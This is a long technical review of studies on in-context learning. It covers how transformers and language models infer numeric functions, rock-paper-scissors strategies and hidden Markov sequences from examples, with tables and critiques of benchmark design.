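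Suppose the demonstrations are (1, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 7), and the query is x = 10. Nearest-neighbour copying, which repeats the output of the closest input, gives 7. Fitting the line y = 2x + 1 gives 21. At x = 2.1 the two methods give 5 and 5.2, a difference that a little noise would hide. So a query far outside the range of the demonstrations distinguishes copying from fitting much better than a query within it.

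Even the answer 21 relies on a prior, since the curve y = 2x + 1 + 0.01(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) passes through the same three points and gives 26.04 at x = 10.

Two lines of research use such tasks, and their results are easy to confuse. In one, researchers train small transformers from scratch on functions alone, with no language data. In the other, they give ordinary language models pairs of numbers as text.

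### Small transformers trained only on functions

Later work on small networks followed the approach of Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. They used linear functions of 20 inputs, in which each input has its own coefficient, so 20 examples without noise are just enough to determine the function. They trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on about 32 million such functions, then tested it on new ones. They compared it with least squares, the standard method for finding the coefficients that fit best. Errors were scaled so that always answering zero would give an error of 1. The error of least squares fell to zero after 20 examples, while the transformer's was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

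Memorizing the training functions can't explain this result, because even the closest match among them would have left an error of about 0.2. The network had learned a procedure that works on new functions, and its error rose little when the researchers doubled the size of the query inputs.

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, tested models further outside the training range. They trained transformers on lines y = ax + b, with a, b and x all between −5 and 5, so the largest output possible in training was 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. Given demonstrations of y = 9x, their largest model's predictions followed the line up to about 30 and then levelled off. Training on a wider range raised this limit but made predictions for small values less accurate.

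They also compared their networks with a crude form of copying, a rule that averages the outputs of the three nearest examples. On lines like those in training, the largest network's error was almost zero and the rule's was 0.03. When the coefficients were ten times as spread out, the network's error rose to 64.6 and the rule's to 4.0.

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) looked for the cause in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*. They trained transformers on polynomials of degree 1 to 6 with coefficients between −1 and 1, then tested them on polynomials with a wider range of coefficients. The examples contained no noise, so least squares stayed exact at every range. The table gives mean squared errors for straight lines. The last row, calculated from the ranges, is added here for scale.

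| Range of the coefficients | −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Transformer trained without final normalisation | 0.000004 | 0.025 | 0.63 | 5.11 | 35.98 |
| Polynomial kernel regression | 0.00002 | 0.00009 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.002 |
| Always answering 0 | 0.44 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 11.1 | 44.4 |

Part of the explanation is final normalisation, in which a standard transformer rescales its internal vector to a roughly fixed length just before it produces an answer. A fixed read-out from a vector of limited length can give only a limited range of numbers, so Naim and colleagues proved that no such network can follow a sloping line indefinitely. But as the second row shows, networks trained without this step failed in much the same way. The researchers also multiplied every output in the prompt by the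 same factor. A least-squares prediction grows by that factor, but the predictions of both kinds of transformer grew by less. So the networks were evidently not doing a sound regression internally and then clipping the result.

The researchers also suspect the network's attention to earlier parts of the prompt. When the query moved far outside the training range, attention in the first layer narrowed to the equivalent of about 1.8 positions in the prompt. But spreading attention more evenly did not fix the failure, either in a network that was already trained or in a new one trained that way. Narrow attention therefore accompanies the failure, but the evidence that it causes the failure is weak.

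More varied training can help networks learn functions unlike those they were trained on. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used linear functions of ten inputs and treated each function's coefficients as an arrow in ten-dimensional space. In training, the arrow always pointed within a certain angle of one fixed direction. If that angle was less than about 120 degrees, the networks did well only on functions within the training range. Above that, they did about equally well on functions whose arrows pointed in any direction, including opposite the fixed one.

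An ideal Bayesian learner whose prior matched the training functions exactly would have failed on other functions, because it would have assigned them zero probability. The networks generalised because they were not ideal in this sense. With few examples, however, the narrowly trained networks beat least squares on familiar functions. The results from Goddard and colleagues are compatible with the failures in the table, because they report success with new directions and shorter arrows, whereas the failures come from larger coefficients.

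The ceiling probably doesn't apply to language models, because the small networks produce a number directly, while a language model writes it digit by digit. Limits on its internal vector restrict the scores it can give to the next digit, not the size of the number it can write. But the small networks' results are still a warning about test design for language models. A near-perfect score on functions like those in training is weak evidence of how well a model will do on other functions, and nobody outside the company knows what a commercial language model was trained on.

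### Language models given pairs of numbers as text

In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison of language models with an optimal learner. They drew their functions from Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the outputs at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Its kernel is a formula that gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs, here based on the distance between the inputs.

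The kernel determines how smooth the functions are. The squared exponential kernel produces very smooth curves, and the Matérn ½ kernel produces jagged ones that look like a chart of share prices. Each has a length scale, which sets how far apart two inputs can be before their outputs become nearly unrelated. With a length scale of 1, the outputs for two inputs 0.1 apart have a correlation of 0.995 under the squared exponential kernel and 0.905 under Matérn ½.

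Someone who knows the kernel can calculate the best prediction at a new input x*:

m(x*) = k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

Here y is the list of outputs in the demonstrations, K holds the covariances between the demonstrated inputs, and k* holds the covariances between each of them and the new input. The noise has variance σ², and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of the outputs seen so far. Nearby examples generally count for more, and examples that repeat each other's information count for less. With a single demonstration (x₁, y₁), the formula reduces to

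m(x*) = y₁ × k(x*, x₁) / (k(x₁, x₁) + σ²)

If the noise varies as much as the function does and the new input equals the old one, the best prediction is half of y₁, whereas copying the old output would give y₁ itself, including its noise.

Akata and colleagues used both kernels, with length scales of 1 and 8, and functions of one to four inputs. They drew 200 functions for each combination and evaluated each function at 50 random points, with every input between 0 and 29. The prompt contained 0 to 49 demonstrations followed by a new input, along with an instruction to reply with only a number. The main tests used compressed versions of the open Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights.

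The Qwen3 models were compared with two reference learners. One was regression with the Gaussian process that had generated the function, whose error is roughly the lowest achievable. The other was nearest-neighbour copying, which shows how well a model could do by repeating an output from the prompt. The Qwen3 models' errors were generally well below those of copying and approached those of the Gaussian process as the number of demonstrations grew. The two larger models did about equally well, and both did better than the smallest.

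On functions with a short length scale, the models had lower errors than the Gaussian process after a few demonstrations. No learner can beat the true optimum on average, so either this result was due to chance or the Gaussian process was not quite optimal.

The comparison with copying may be much less impressive than it looks. According to the paper, the functions and the noise both had a variance of 0.001. If so, always answering zero would give an average error of about 0.036. Copying could not do better, even from a neighbour at the same input, because each output has its own noise. A model could therefore match or beat copying by answering zero, without learning anything about the function. Even perfect knowledge of the function would reduce the error only to 0.025. The paper uses a function variance of 1 in a later analysis, so the 0.001 may be a misprint, and with the larger variance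 copying would be a strong baseline. Either way, the fall in error towards the Gaussian-process curve is better evidence of learning, because the error from always answering zero does not fall with more demonstrations.

Akata and colleagues were also impressed that errors were about as low with four inputs as with one. But 49 points are spread thinly over a four-dimensional space of this size, and the nearest is typically about 7 units from the query. With the short length scale, that point's output is practically unrelated to the one the model has to predict, so answering with the average is about the best any learner can do.

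Among the other models, Google's Gemma-3 models did fairly well. Among the Llama models, only the one with 70 billion weights ever beat copying, and only occasionally. The smallest Llama gave answers far outside the range of the data. Mistral's models did very badly, and the one with 24 billion weights apparently did worse than the one with 7 billion.

### Do the models expect rough functions?

The researchers then tried to find the models' inductive bias, the kind of function a learner favours when more than one fits the data. They calculated how probable each prediction would be under Gaussian processes with different kernels. For functions of one input, the predictions were most probable under the jagged Matérn ½ kernel and least probable under the squared exponential, even when the true function was smooth. People, by contrast, tend to favour smooth functions.

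Akata and colleagues themselves show why this result is doubtful. A jagged function could go almost anywhere between two known points, so its kernel spreads probability widely and nearly any prediction fits it tolerably well. A smooth kernel makes narrow forecasts, so even small misses count heavily against it. When the researchers replaced the language model with a Gaussian process that used the smooth kernel, the method still identified the kernel as jagged. Since the method was wrong about a learner whose kernel was known, it can't establish the language model's bias.

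After a correction for this effect, smoother kernels fitted the models' predictions better in some cases, though still with short length scales. With three or four inputs, the squared exponential kernel fitted best even without the correction. The results suggest that the models predicted as if outputs changed over shorter distances than they really did, but a bias toward jagged curves is unproven.

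A model's predictions about functions depend on its training, and a modest amount of further training can change them. The researchers trained a small set of added weights on smooth functions of one input, either by showing the model the right answers (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding predictions with small errors (reinforcement learning). Both methods brought its errors closer to those of the Gaussian process. In the 8-billion-weight model, 2,000 training steps also made predictions for smooth functions more probable under the smooth kernel, by similar amounts with either method. For jagged functions, that probability fell after supervised training and rose after reinforcement learning. The researchers take this as a sign that reinforcement learning generalises better, although for Llama they attribute similar gains partly to less erratic answers.

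### Variable names bring the prior back

Using numbers does little to remove a model's prior if the words around them supply one. *Learning vs Retrieval* (2024) distinguishes learning from retrieval in regression, much as Pan and colleagues distinguished task learning from task recognition. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the balance between learning and retrieval in five models about a year old: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B.

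One of the 25 tasks concerns how far a beam bends under a load. The bending is proportional to 1 / (width × depth³), so depth matters much more than width. Width and depth were equal in every demonstration, so it was impossible to tell from the examples which input was which. The query used unequal values, for which the roles matter. For a width of 1 and a depth of 2, the formula gives 1/8, but with the roles swapped it gives 1/2. The models mostly assigned the roles according to the inputs' names, and swapping the names usually reversed the predicted relation. When the inputs had neutral descriptions, the predictions favoured neither assignment.

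Ma and colleagues then replaced some or all of the demonstrations in 12 tasks with diagnostic ones that contradicted the relation implied by the names. They scored predictions from +1, for that relation, to −1, for its reverse. When all five examples contradicted the relation, the median score fell from 0 to −0.86 without names, and from 0.89 to only −0.24 with them. On one task, about soil strength, the models' predictions followed the implied relation even when all five examples contradicted it.

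With 20 examples in the prompt, the influence of the names declined towards zero as more of the examples contradicted them. The researchers fitted an ideal Bayesian learner to the cases with up to five contradicting examples and used it to predict the rest. Its predictions correlated with the observed influence at 0.87 or more for every model except DeepSeek-V3.2, one of five tested, on which names had little effect to begin with. In the five-example test, the share of the prediction that came from the names ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash, so the amount of evidence needed to override the same expectation can differ greatly between capable models.

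Column names help when the target is ordinary. On 20 real scientific datasets with five examples each, correct names raised the models' median share of explained variation by about 34 percentage points. With 100 examples, the gain was 4 points. Shuffling the names among the columns almost eliminated the five-example gain.

### The question's format changes the inferred function

A model's predictions also depend on how the experimenter asks for them. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave several models, including GPT-4o, a few points from simple curves and kept the points fixed while changing the rest of the prompt. Telling a model the right family of curves brought its predictions closer to the true function, and telling it a wrong family moved them further away.

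They also compared asking about each new input in a separate prompt with asking about all the inputs at once. When a model answers a list, it predicts each answer from text that includes its earlier answers. The resulting curves were coherent but fitted the original points less well than the separate answers did. Warning the model that many functions fit the data made the separate answers more varied where the data constrained the function least, as it should, but affected the lists much less.

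The order of the points also changed the models' predictions, even though the function was the same. A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel ends with the same predictions whatever the order. The models' confidence often fell and then recovered as points arrived, and the drop came later when the most informative points came last.

A function can be familiar to a language model even when the prompt doesn't name it. Lei and Cooper had GPT-4o help search for the lowest point of the Branin function, a standard test for optimisation software, but the prompt described it only as an unknown function. The search got better results with GPT-4o's separate predictions than with a Gaussian process. This advantage disappeared when the researchers moved the low points to unfamiliar places.

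Any report that a model "inferred" a function should therefore include the prompt. All these variations also matter when the target is an agent. A forecaster asked for an agent's next twenty decisions in one reply may increasingly rely on its own earlier forecasts instead of the log.

### When the function changes partway through

In most of these experiments, a single function generates all the examples. *Learning to Adapt* (2026) points out that this is unrealistic and studies models trained on functions that drift during the prompt. Rød, Streit and colleagues tested an abrupt change in *When Context Sticks* (2026). They trained small transformers from scratch on linear and quadratic functions of two inputs, then gave them up to 20 examples of a linear function followed by up to 20 of a quadratic one. The transformers had to predict the quadratic function's next output.

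Without linear examples, a network needed only a few quadratic ones to bring the error close to zero. The error was generally larger when more linear examples came first. Further quadratic examples reduced the error, but each helped less than the one before. The same happened when the quadratic function came first.

Training order made a large difference. Networks trained on linear functions and then quadratic ones recovered fastest from a switch to the quadratic function, but they had become worse at linear functions. Networks trained on both kinds in random order throughout recovered least.

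These examples contain no noise, so a single point off the line shows that the line no longer holds. A learner that allowed for a switch could then discard the old examples and determine the quadratic function's two coefficients from two or three new ones. But no training prompt contained a switch, so the networks had no chance to learn that one could happen. Rød and colleagues didn't compare the networks with a reference learner, and they warn against applying their measurements to leading language models. The pretrained models that Kossen and colleagues tested with changing labels tended to follow the most recent examples instead.

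Both tendencies can cause mistakes. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of models that learn from logs of actions and rewards, lists "stale imitation", in which a model keeps copying behaviour that used to earn high rewards. It also lists "over-forgetting", in which a model discards old examples that later become useful again. The greater risk depends on how often the target changes, which is seldom clear from a few recent examples.

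### From a curve to an agent's rule

Success with numbers is stronger evidence than success with flipped labels, because there are unlimited possible functions and the flipped-label tests had only two possible mappings. In the nameless tasks of Ma and colleagues, recent models usually needed only five examples to work out which input played which role, and a model that does this is learning from the demonstrations.

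The model may still not have found a rule, because a function drawn from a Gaussian process has no short formula to discover. The best learner predicts with a weighted sum of the known outputs, and far from the known inputs its prediction returns to the average. The test of Akata and colleagues also rarely calls for extrapolation. With one input variable and 49 demonstrations drawn from the same range as the query, the query falls outside all of them only 4% of the time. Their results show that some language models interpolate well, but could not show that a model would answer 21 in the example at the start.

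Interpolation works when nearby inputs have similar outputs, which is often not true of an agent's choices. Suppose the refund agent approves orders under 50 dollars unless the customer has already made two claims that month. A customer with two claims that month asks for a refund on a 20-dollar mug. The log contains hundreds of similar orders that the agent approved, so a forecaster that weighs cases by overall similarity will predict approval. Predicting the refusal requires recognizing that the number of earlier claims overrides the other details, and a model can fit smooth curves well without being able to do this.

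Poor results with numbers are also weak evidence of how a model would do with agents. The models in these tests mostly had to reply with only a number, so arithmetic errors counted against them even if they had recognised the pattern. The best current models can write out their calculations or write a program that fits the data. Stating the equation is a separate test. A model may not need arithmetic to predict an agent that follows a simple "if" rule.

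The tests also don't cover systems whose output depends on what happened earlier, except where the experimenter switches the function. The function y = 2x + 1 always gives 9 at x = 4, but a player's next move in a game may depend on whether their last move won.

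## Use a rule that depends on earlier moves

Suppose one player in rock-paper-scissors always copies the opponent's previous move, and the opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors. The copier then plays each move a third of the time. A forecaster that predicts the copier's moves from these frequencies alone will be right 33% of the time, while one that uses the copying rule will always be right.

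A forecaster needs only a few rounds to find the rule. If it allows for a 10% chance of error in each round, a copied move has a probability of 0.9 under the copying rule and one third under random play. Each copied move therefore multiplies the odds in favour of copying by 2.7, and ten in a row multiply them by about 20,000. Even if the forecaster initially considered random play a thousand times more likely than copying, it would then favour copying by about 20 to 1. A move that breaks the rule divides the odds by 6.7, but two more copied moves more than offset this.

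But ten rounds against this opponent can't distinguish "copy the opponent's last move" from "beat your own last move." Because the opponent cycles, each of the copier's moves also beats the copier's previous move, so both rules predict the same moves. They first differ in the round after the opponent breaks the cycle, so a longer log helps only if it includes such a round.

A rule's order is the number of earlier rounds it depends on. A player who chooses at random in fixed proportions has a rule of order zero, and a copier has a rule of order one.

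### Naming a player from a list

Wang and colleagues designed the experiment in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* to distinguish learning how often a player makes each move from learning a rule that depends on earlier moves. Sixteen of their rock-paper-scissors players ignore earlier moves. Three of these always make the same move, and the rest choose at random in fixed proportions, such as 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. Three other players react to the opponent's previous move. One copies it, one plays the move that would have beaten it, and one plays the move that would have lost to it.

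The prompt described all 19 strategies and gave the record of a game, and the model had to identify which strategy each player was using. At most one of the two players was reactive. The model only had to pick the right rule from a list, which is easier than producing it without one.

All seven models or settings the researchers tested identified reactive players less often than non-reactive ones, and the difference was statistically significant for all but GPT-5. When the record grew from 100 to 1,000 rounds, accuracy fell for all seven on non-reactive players and for nearly all on reactive players. The table shows how often four of them identified a reactive player.

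| Reactive players identified | 100 rounds | 200 rounds | 500 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 82% | 88% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 84% | 70% | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58% | 52% | 34% | 40% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 42% | 48% | 44% | 14% |

Each figure is based on 100 players, so DeepSeek Reasoner's small decline could be due to chance, but DeepSeek Chat's collapse is too large for that. Both are DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but only Reasoner uses an extended reasoning stage. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini ran at a low reasoning setting, and none of these models is among the strongest of late 2026.

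Layout also had a large effect. When the researchers put the 100 rounds in a table, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 72% to 98% on non-reactive players but fell from 58% to 29% on reactive players. The table seems to have made the model less likely to call any player reactive, without changing how well it could tell the two kinds apart.

Wang and colleagues used a maximum-likelihood learner to check that the records contained enough evidence. It calculates how probable the recorded moves would be under each strategy on the list, then picks the strategy that makes them most probable. It scored 100% at every length.

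That is expected for the reactive players, since a hundred moves that all obey one rule leave little doubt. The result is surprisingly good for the others. One of them uses proportions of 50%, 25% and 25%, and two use 50%, 33% and 17% in different orders. By a rough calculation, if the moves were independent random draws, even the best learner would misidentify the 50/25/25 player about one time in five after 100 rounds. The recorded games probably matched the stated proportions more closely than independent draws would. In that case, 100 rounds were already enough to identify the players, and the other 900 only added more moves to count.

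### Writing the next thousand rounds

In a second experiment, four of the set-ups got 1,000 rounds, named the players and then wrote the next 1,000 rounds for both. Wang and colleagues separately scored the names, the proportions of moves and how well the reactive player followed its rule. To score rule-following, they compared each of that player's moves with the one the rule required, given the game as the model had written it so far.

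Models followed the rule more often when they had named the player correctly. But even with a wrong name, they often simulated a player whose moves were in nearly the right proportions. In 62.1% of the cases with a wrong strategy, the proportions were within 0.10 of the true ones, so changing at most one move in ten would have made them exact. In 41.8%, they were within 0.02.

The instructions may have lowered some of the scores for obeying the rule. They told the models to avoid short repeated patterns, and to avoid long runs of one move unless the strategy strongly implied them. But a copier whose opponent always plays rock should play only rock.

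A model that writes 1,000 rounds in one go also has to keep track of its own earlier output. To find out how much this contributed to the failures, the researchers used teacher forcing, which means supplying the true history at every step and asking only for the next move, so that a mistake can't affect later forecasts. This is a fixed-history test, in which a model forecasts the next move of a recorded game without influencing the game.

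| Model | Named both players correctly | Next move correct, given the true history | Next move correct, where the model had identified the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 78% | 93.3% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 82.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 26% | 54.2% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 18% | 52.5% | 66.7% |

Random guessing would give 33%, but that is too low a bar. A copier plays each move as often as its opponent does, and most opponents on the list play one or two moves half the time each. If the opponents came evenly from the list, a forecaster that always named the reactive player's commonest move would be right about 58% of the time. Without the three opponents who never vary, it would be right about 49% of the time. So GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek Chat did no better overall than a frequency count could have done, while DeepSeek Reasoner and GPT-5 did much better. (The scores in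 the third column are all multiples of 1/120, which suggests one forecast for each of 120 games. The bottom two models would then differ by only two forecasts.)

For the two stronger models, some of the failures in the long simulations therefore came from having to keep applying the rule. Rule-following declined a little in the early rounds and then levelled off.

Perhaps the most useful result here is that extended reasoning raised DeepSeek's next-move accuracy from 52.5% to 93.3% with the same weights. So a poor score from a model that answers without reasoning is weak evidence about what it could infer with reasoning.

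Reasoning doesn't always help, though. Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, had an agent based on GPT-4o play live against similar programs. The agent often mistook a copier for a player who beats the opponent's last move. Only the version of GPT-4o that chose its moves without written reasoning beat chance against the copier. People had no trouble with the copier, but they too did worse as the rules grew more complex. They won 58% to 67% of rounds against programs that reacted to a single previous move, about 40% against programs whose moves also depended on who had won, and 34%, or about chance, against the most complex program.

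### Rules that look further back

Wang and colleagues tried harder rules on DeepSeek Reasoner, the best of the four models they tested. One rule was to play the move that neither player had made in the last round, and another was to play the move that neither had made in the last two rounds. Rules were harder to follow when they depended on the last two rounds, but not when they depended on both players' moves. The model still identified the players well and most of its moves were still right, but it completed fewer stretches of 100 rounds without a mistake.

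The researchers then replaced the game with sequences of the letters A, B and C. A table gave the probability of each letter based on the one, two, four or eight letters before it. The prompt contained 256 or 2,048 letters, and the models had to continue the sequence. Some prompts also included the table.

A simple program can learn such a process by counting. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes the best learner for a rule of known order k, which counts what followed each run of k symbols and then smooths the counts:

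p(next symbol | last k symbols) = (times this symbol followed this run + α) / (times this run occurred + α × number of symbols)

The smoothing constant α depends on the learner's prior, and 1 is a common choice. If A has followed B seven times out of nine, the estimate with α = 1 is 8/12, or 67%. This works well as long as each run appears often enough, which becomes unlikely as the order rises.

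| Order | Possible runs | Average occurrences in 256 letters | Average occurrences in 2,048 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 85 | 682 |
| 2 | 9 | 28 | 227 |
| 4 | 81 | 3 | 25 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 0.04 | 0.3 |

Wang and colleagues measured how much more probable the models' continuations were under the true table than under the overall letter frequencies. The gain was often positive for orders one to four. At order eight it fell sharply for most models and became negative for several. It fell much less for a counting program that used shorter runs whenever it had not seen the full one. Giving the models a longer sequence or the table itself did not reliably restore their gain.

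The researchers conclude that the models have trouble keeping to high-order rules. That is probably right, but the order-eight test is harsh. With 2,048 letters, most possible runs of eight never appear, so no learner could recover most of the table. The counting program succeeded by using shorter runs, as the researchers acknowledge. When the prompt did include the table, the model had to find the right row among as many as 6,561 for every letter it wrote.

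Their second measure, which compares the letter frequencies after each run with the true probabilities, is less reliable at order eight. If a run occurs only once in a continuation, one letter follows it 100% of the time, so even a perfect generator would appear to have the wrong probabilities, a problem the first measure doesn't have.

### Learning the bias of a coin

Other researchers have reported much better results with sequences, using smaller models. Their simplest test uses coin flips, which have order zero. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave open models a list of flips and measured the probability each model assigned to "heads" as the next word.

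With no flips in the prompt, every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in words hardly changed this for models without instruction tuning, which kept giving heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Example flips worked better, with just three improving the forecasts considerably, though even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's bias.

The researchers also changed the coin's chance of heads from 75% to 25% halfway through, and fitted a formula to the forecasts. The formula keeps a running score for heads and another for tails. At each flip, it multiplies both scores by a number γ between 0 and 1, then adds 1 to the score of the side that came up. The forecast probability of heads is the heads score divided by the sum of the two scores. A lower γ gives older flips less weight, while a γ of 1 counts every flip equally, as Bayes' rule requires for a coin that never changes.

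The best-fitting discount factor was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version. Gupta and colleagues describe the models as updating in a Bayesian way with a slight discount. That description fits 0.88 but not 0.47, at which the last two flips carry 78% of the weight. The researchers also write that instruction tuning generally shortens a model's memory. In their figures it does so for Llama and Gemma, but Mistral 7B's factor rose from 0.69 to 0.91. Some discounting was sensible because the coin did change.

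*BayesBench* (2026) provides a check using coins whose chance of heads stays fixed. The model saw one flip per turn for 100 turns, and the reference forecast was (1 + number of heads) / (2 + number of flips), which gives 70% after six heads in eight flips. The models' forecasts usually moved in the right direction, more clearly so for larger models. But smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. Increasing model size improved the direction of the updates more than their accuracy.

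A coin test can only show that a model learns frequencies. The chance of heads doesn't depend on the previous flip, so the model has no conditional rule to learn.

### Sequences driven by an unseen state

Hidden Markov models are a harder test. In these processes, an unseen state changes at random from step to step and influences what an observer sees. Suppose a player is either bold or cautious and keeps the same mood from one round to the next 90% of the time. The player chooses rock 80% of the time when bold and 20% of the time when cautious. Both moods are equally likely at the start, so the chance of rock in the first round is 50%.

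If the player then chooses rock, the probability that the mood was bold rises to 80%. The probability of a bold mood in the next round is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. The chance of another rock is therefore 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2, or 64%. After a second rock, the chance of rock in the following round is 70%. Every earlier move affects the forecast, though older moves affect it less, so no fixed number of recent moves is enough to calculate it exactly.

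Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, tested open Qwen and Llama models on 234 such processes. The models saw between 4 and 2,048 symbols from a process, with no description of it, and the researchers compared the models' predictions with those of an algorithm that knew the process's true probabilities. In many settings, the models' accuracy came within 2.5 percentage points of the algorithm's. The models' accuracy almost always improved with more symbols, and they generally learned faster than standard statistical methods from the same sequence.

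The models did best where the process was fairly predictable and the hidden state quickly stopped depending on its earlier values. Where the state changed slowly, or the symbols were nearly random, the models' forecasts often still fell short of the best possible after 2,048 symbols. The good results are less impressive than they sound, because when the state changes quickly, the latest symbol alone is enough for a forecast close to the best possible. A long memory helps mainly when the state changes slowly.

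Dai and colleagues also tested a language model on records of real animals. In one task, a mouse saw an image on the left or right of a screen and earned water if it turned a wheel towards that side. With more than 1,000 trials in the prompt, the language model predicted the choices of seven mice with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a model neuroscientists had built for the purpose. In another task, rats had to learn from experience which side was more rewarding, and this kept changing. Longer records in the prompt barely helped with this task, and the language model did much worse than a specialised one. The rats are closer to the targets that matter most for this question, because what they had learned so far affected each choice.

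In a follow-up, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the same group looked for the method behind the good predictions. They tested 12 open models with up to 8 billion weights, and no single known algorithm matched the models' predictions in every setting. From experiments on one model's internal activations, they concluded that the models do not infer the hidden state optimally. The models seem to use statistics over a limited window of recent symbols, even where a longer memory would improve the forecast.

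Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimated the length of the window in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of them newly designed. Qwen3.5-9B typically forecast about as accurately as a predictor built from the true process but limited to the last three to five symbols. The equivalent window ranged from two to eleven symbols across the processes. On half of the processes in two of the four families, the smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, did no better than a predictor that used only the latest symbol.

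The researchers had chosen processes on which the models predicted well, so these figures may overstate how well the models predict in general. The figures also measure only accuracy, and a model can predict the next symbol well without having recovered the process that produced it. Balcells and colleagues interpret the activations as evidence of something close to optimal inference about the hidden state, but the follow-up by Dai and colleagues contradicts that interpretation.

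### Why the results differ

More capable models can't explain the better results, because the studies that found them used models of 12 billion weights or fewer. The tests differ in several ways, and researchers have examined only some of these differences.

One difference is that the coin and hidden-state studies used the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next symbol, while Wang and colleagues used what the model wrote. A model can assign accurate probabilities and still write a bad sequence. DeepSeek Chat, for instance, was set to always write its most probable next word. If it correctly gave rock a probability of 50% and the other two moves 25% each, it would write rock every time unless something else in the text changed those probabilities. Gupta and colleagues used probabilities because they had found sampled answers unreliable. None of these studies scored the same models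 on the same sequences both ways, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

Wang and colleagues used teacher forcing, which gives a model the true history before each prediction, to test the difference between predicting one step and writing a long continuation. That difference explains part of the trouble DeepSeek Reasoner and GPT-5 had with long simulations, but not the failures of the two weaker models, which also did poorly when given the true history. The published next-move scores cover only rules that depend on the opponent's last move, so it is unknown how well the models would predict the order-eight sequences one letter at a time.

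Studies have tested the order of the rule more thoroughly, and the results of the two groups of studies agree better than their conclusions suggest. In the letter sequences, most models made some use of context up to order four and failed at order eight. Balcells and colleagues found that models' forecasts of hidden-state sequences were about as good as forecasts based on the last three to five symbols. That much memory is often enough for a hidden Markov process, because the influence of older symbols fades, but it is useless for a rule that depends on what happened eight moves ago. However, the two groups used different models and scoring methods, and high order in the letter task also meant very little data for each run. No study has yet shown whether the models failed because of limited memory or because they had too few examples.

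The effect of a longer history probably depends on whether it adds new evidence. In the hidden-state studies, the models were still learning the process after hundreds or thousands of symbols. In the study by Balcells and colleagues, errors kept falling for the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols. The reactive players in the study by Wang and colleagues follow fixed rules without error, so a few dozen rounds are usually enough to identify them, and later rounds repeat the same evidence. A fair test, which neither group has run, would place the rounds that identify the player late in the record, so that a model given 1,000 rounds would have evidence that a model given 100 would not.

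## Play against an opponent whose rule is known

In most of the tests so far, the model read a record of the target's behavior, and its forecasts could not affect what the target did next. An opponent in a live game can learn from the model's moves and use them against it. If the opponent is a computer program, the experimenter can still calculate the probability of each of its moves, and so can score the model's forecasts as well as its winnings.

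### From forecast to payoff

In *Beyond Successful Play*, published in October 2026, Xie and colleagues had models play repeated hide-and-seek. There are two hiding places, 0 and 1, and both players choose at the same time. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. The hider's payoff is the reverse. The researchers describe each round as a chain:

history → forecast → best response → action → payoff

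The history lists both players' earlier moves and the model's payoffs. The forecast is the probability the model gives to each of the opponent's possible moves. The best response is the action with the highest expected payoff under that forecast, so a seeker should look where the hider is more likely to be, and a hider should avoid the place where the seeker is more likely to look. The model may fail to choose the best response, and its payoff also depends on the opponent's move.

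Suppose the model is the seeker and the opponent will hide in place 1 with probability 0.9. Looking there has an expected payoff of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points. The first three rows of the table show the results of different forecasts in this case. In the last row, the opponent is close to random.

| True probability of place 1 | Forecast | Squared error | Where the seeker looks | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
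| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | Place 1 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.1225 | Place 1 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.2025 | Place 0 | −0.8 |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.0016 | Place 0 | −0.04 |

A forecast of 0.55 is far from the truth but gets the same payoff as a perfect one, because the choice depends only on whether the forecast is above or below 0.5. Good play is therefore weak evidence of a good model. In the last row, an almost perfect forecast leads to the wrong choice, though this lowers the payoff only slightly.

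Payoffs also depend on luck. When each round is nearly even, the total for a 50-round match has a standard deviation of about 7 points. Most of the live results below are averages over 20 such matches, and these averages can easily be off by 3 points in either direction. Zero is a useful reference point, because a player who flips a fair coin every round will average zero against any opponent.

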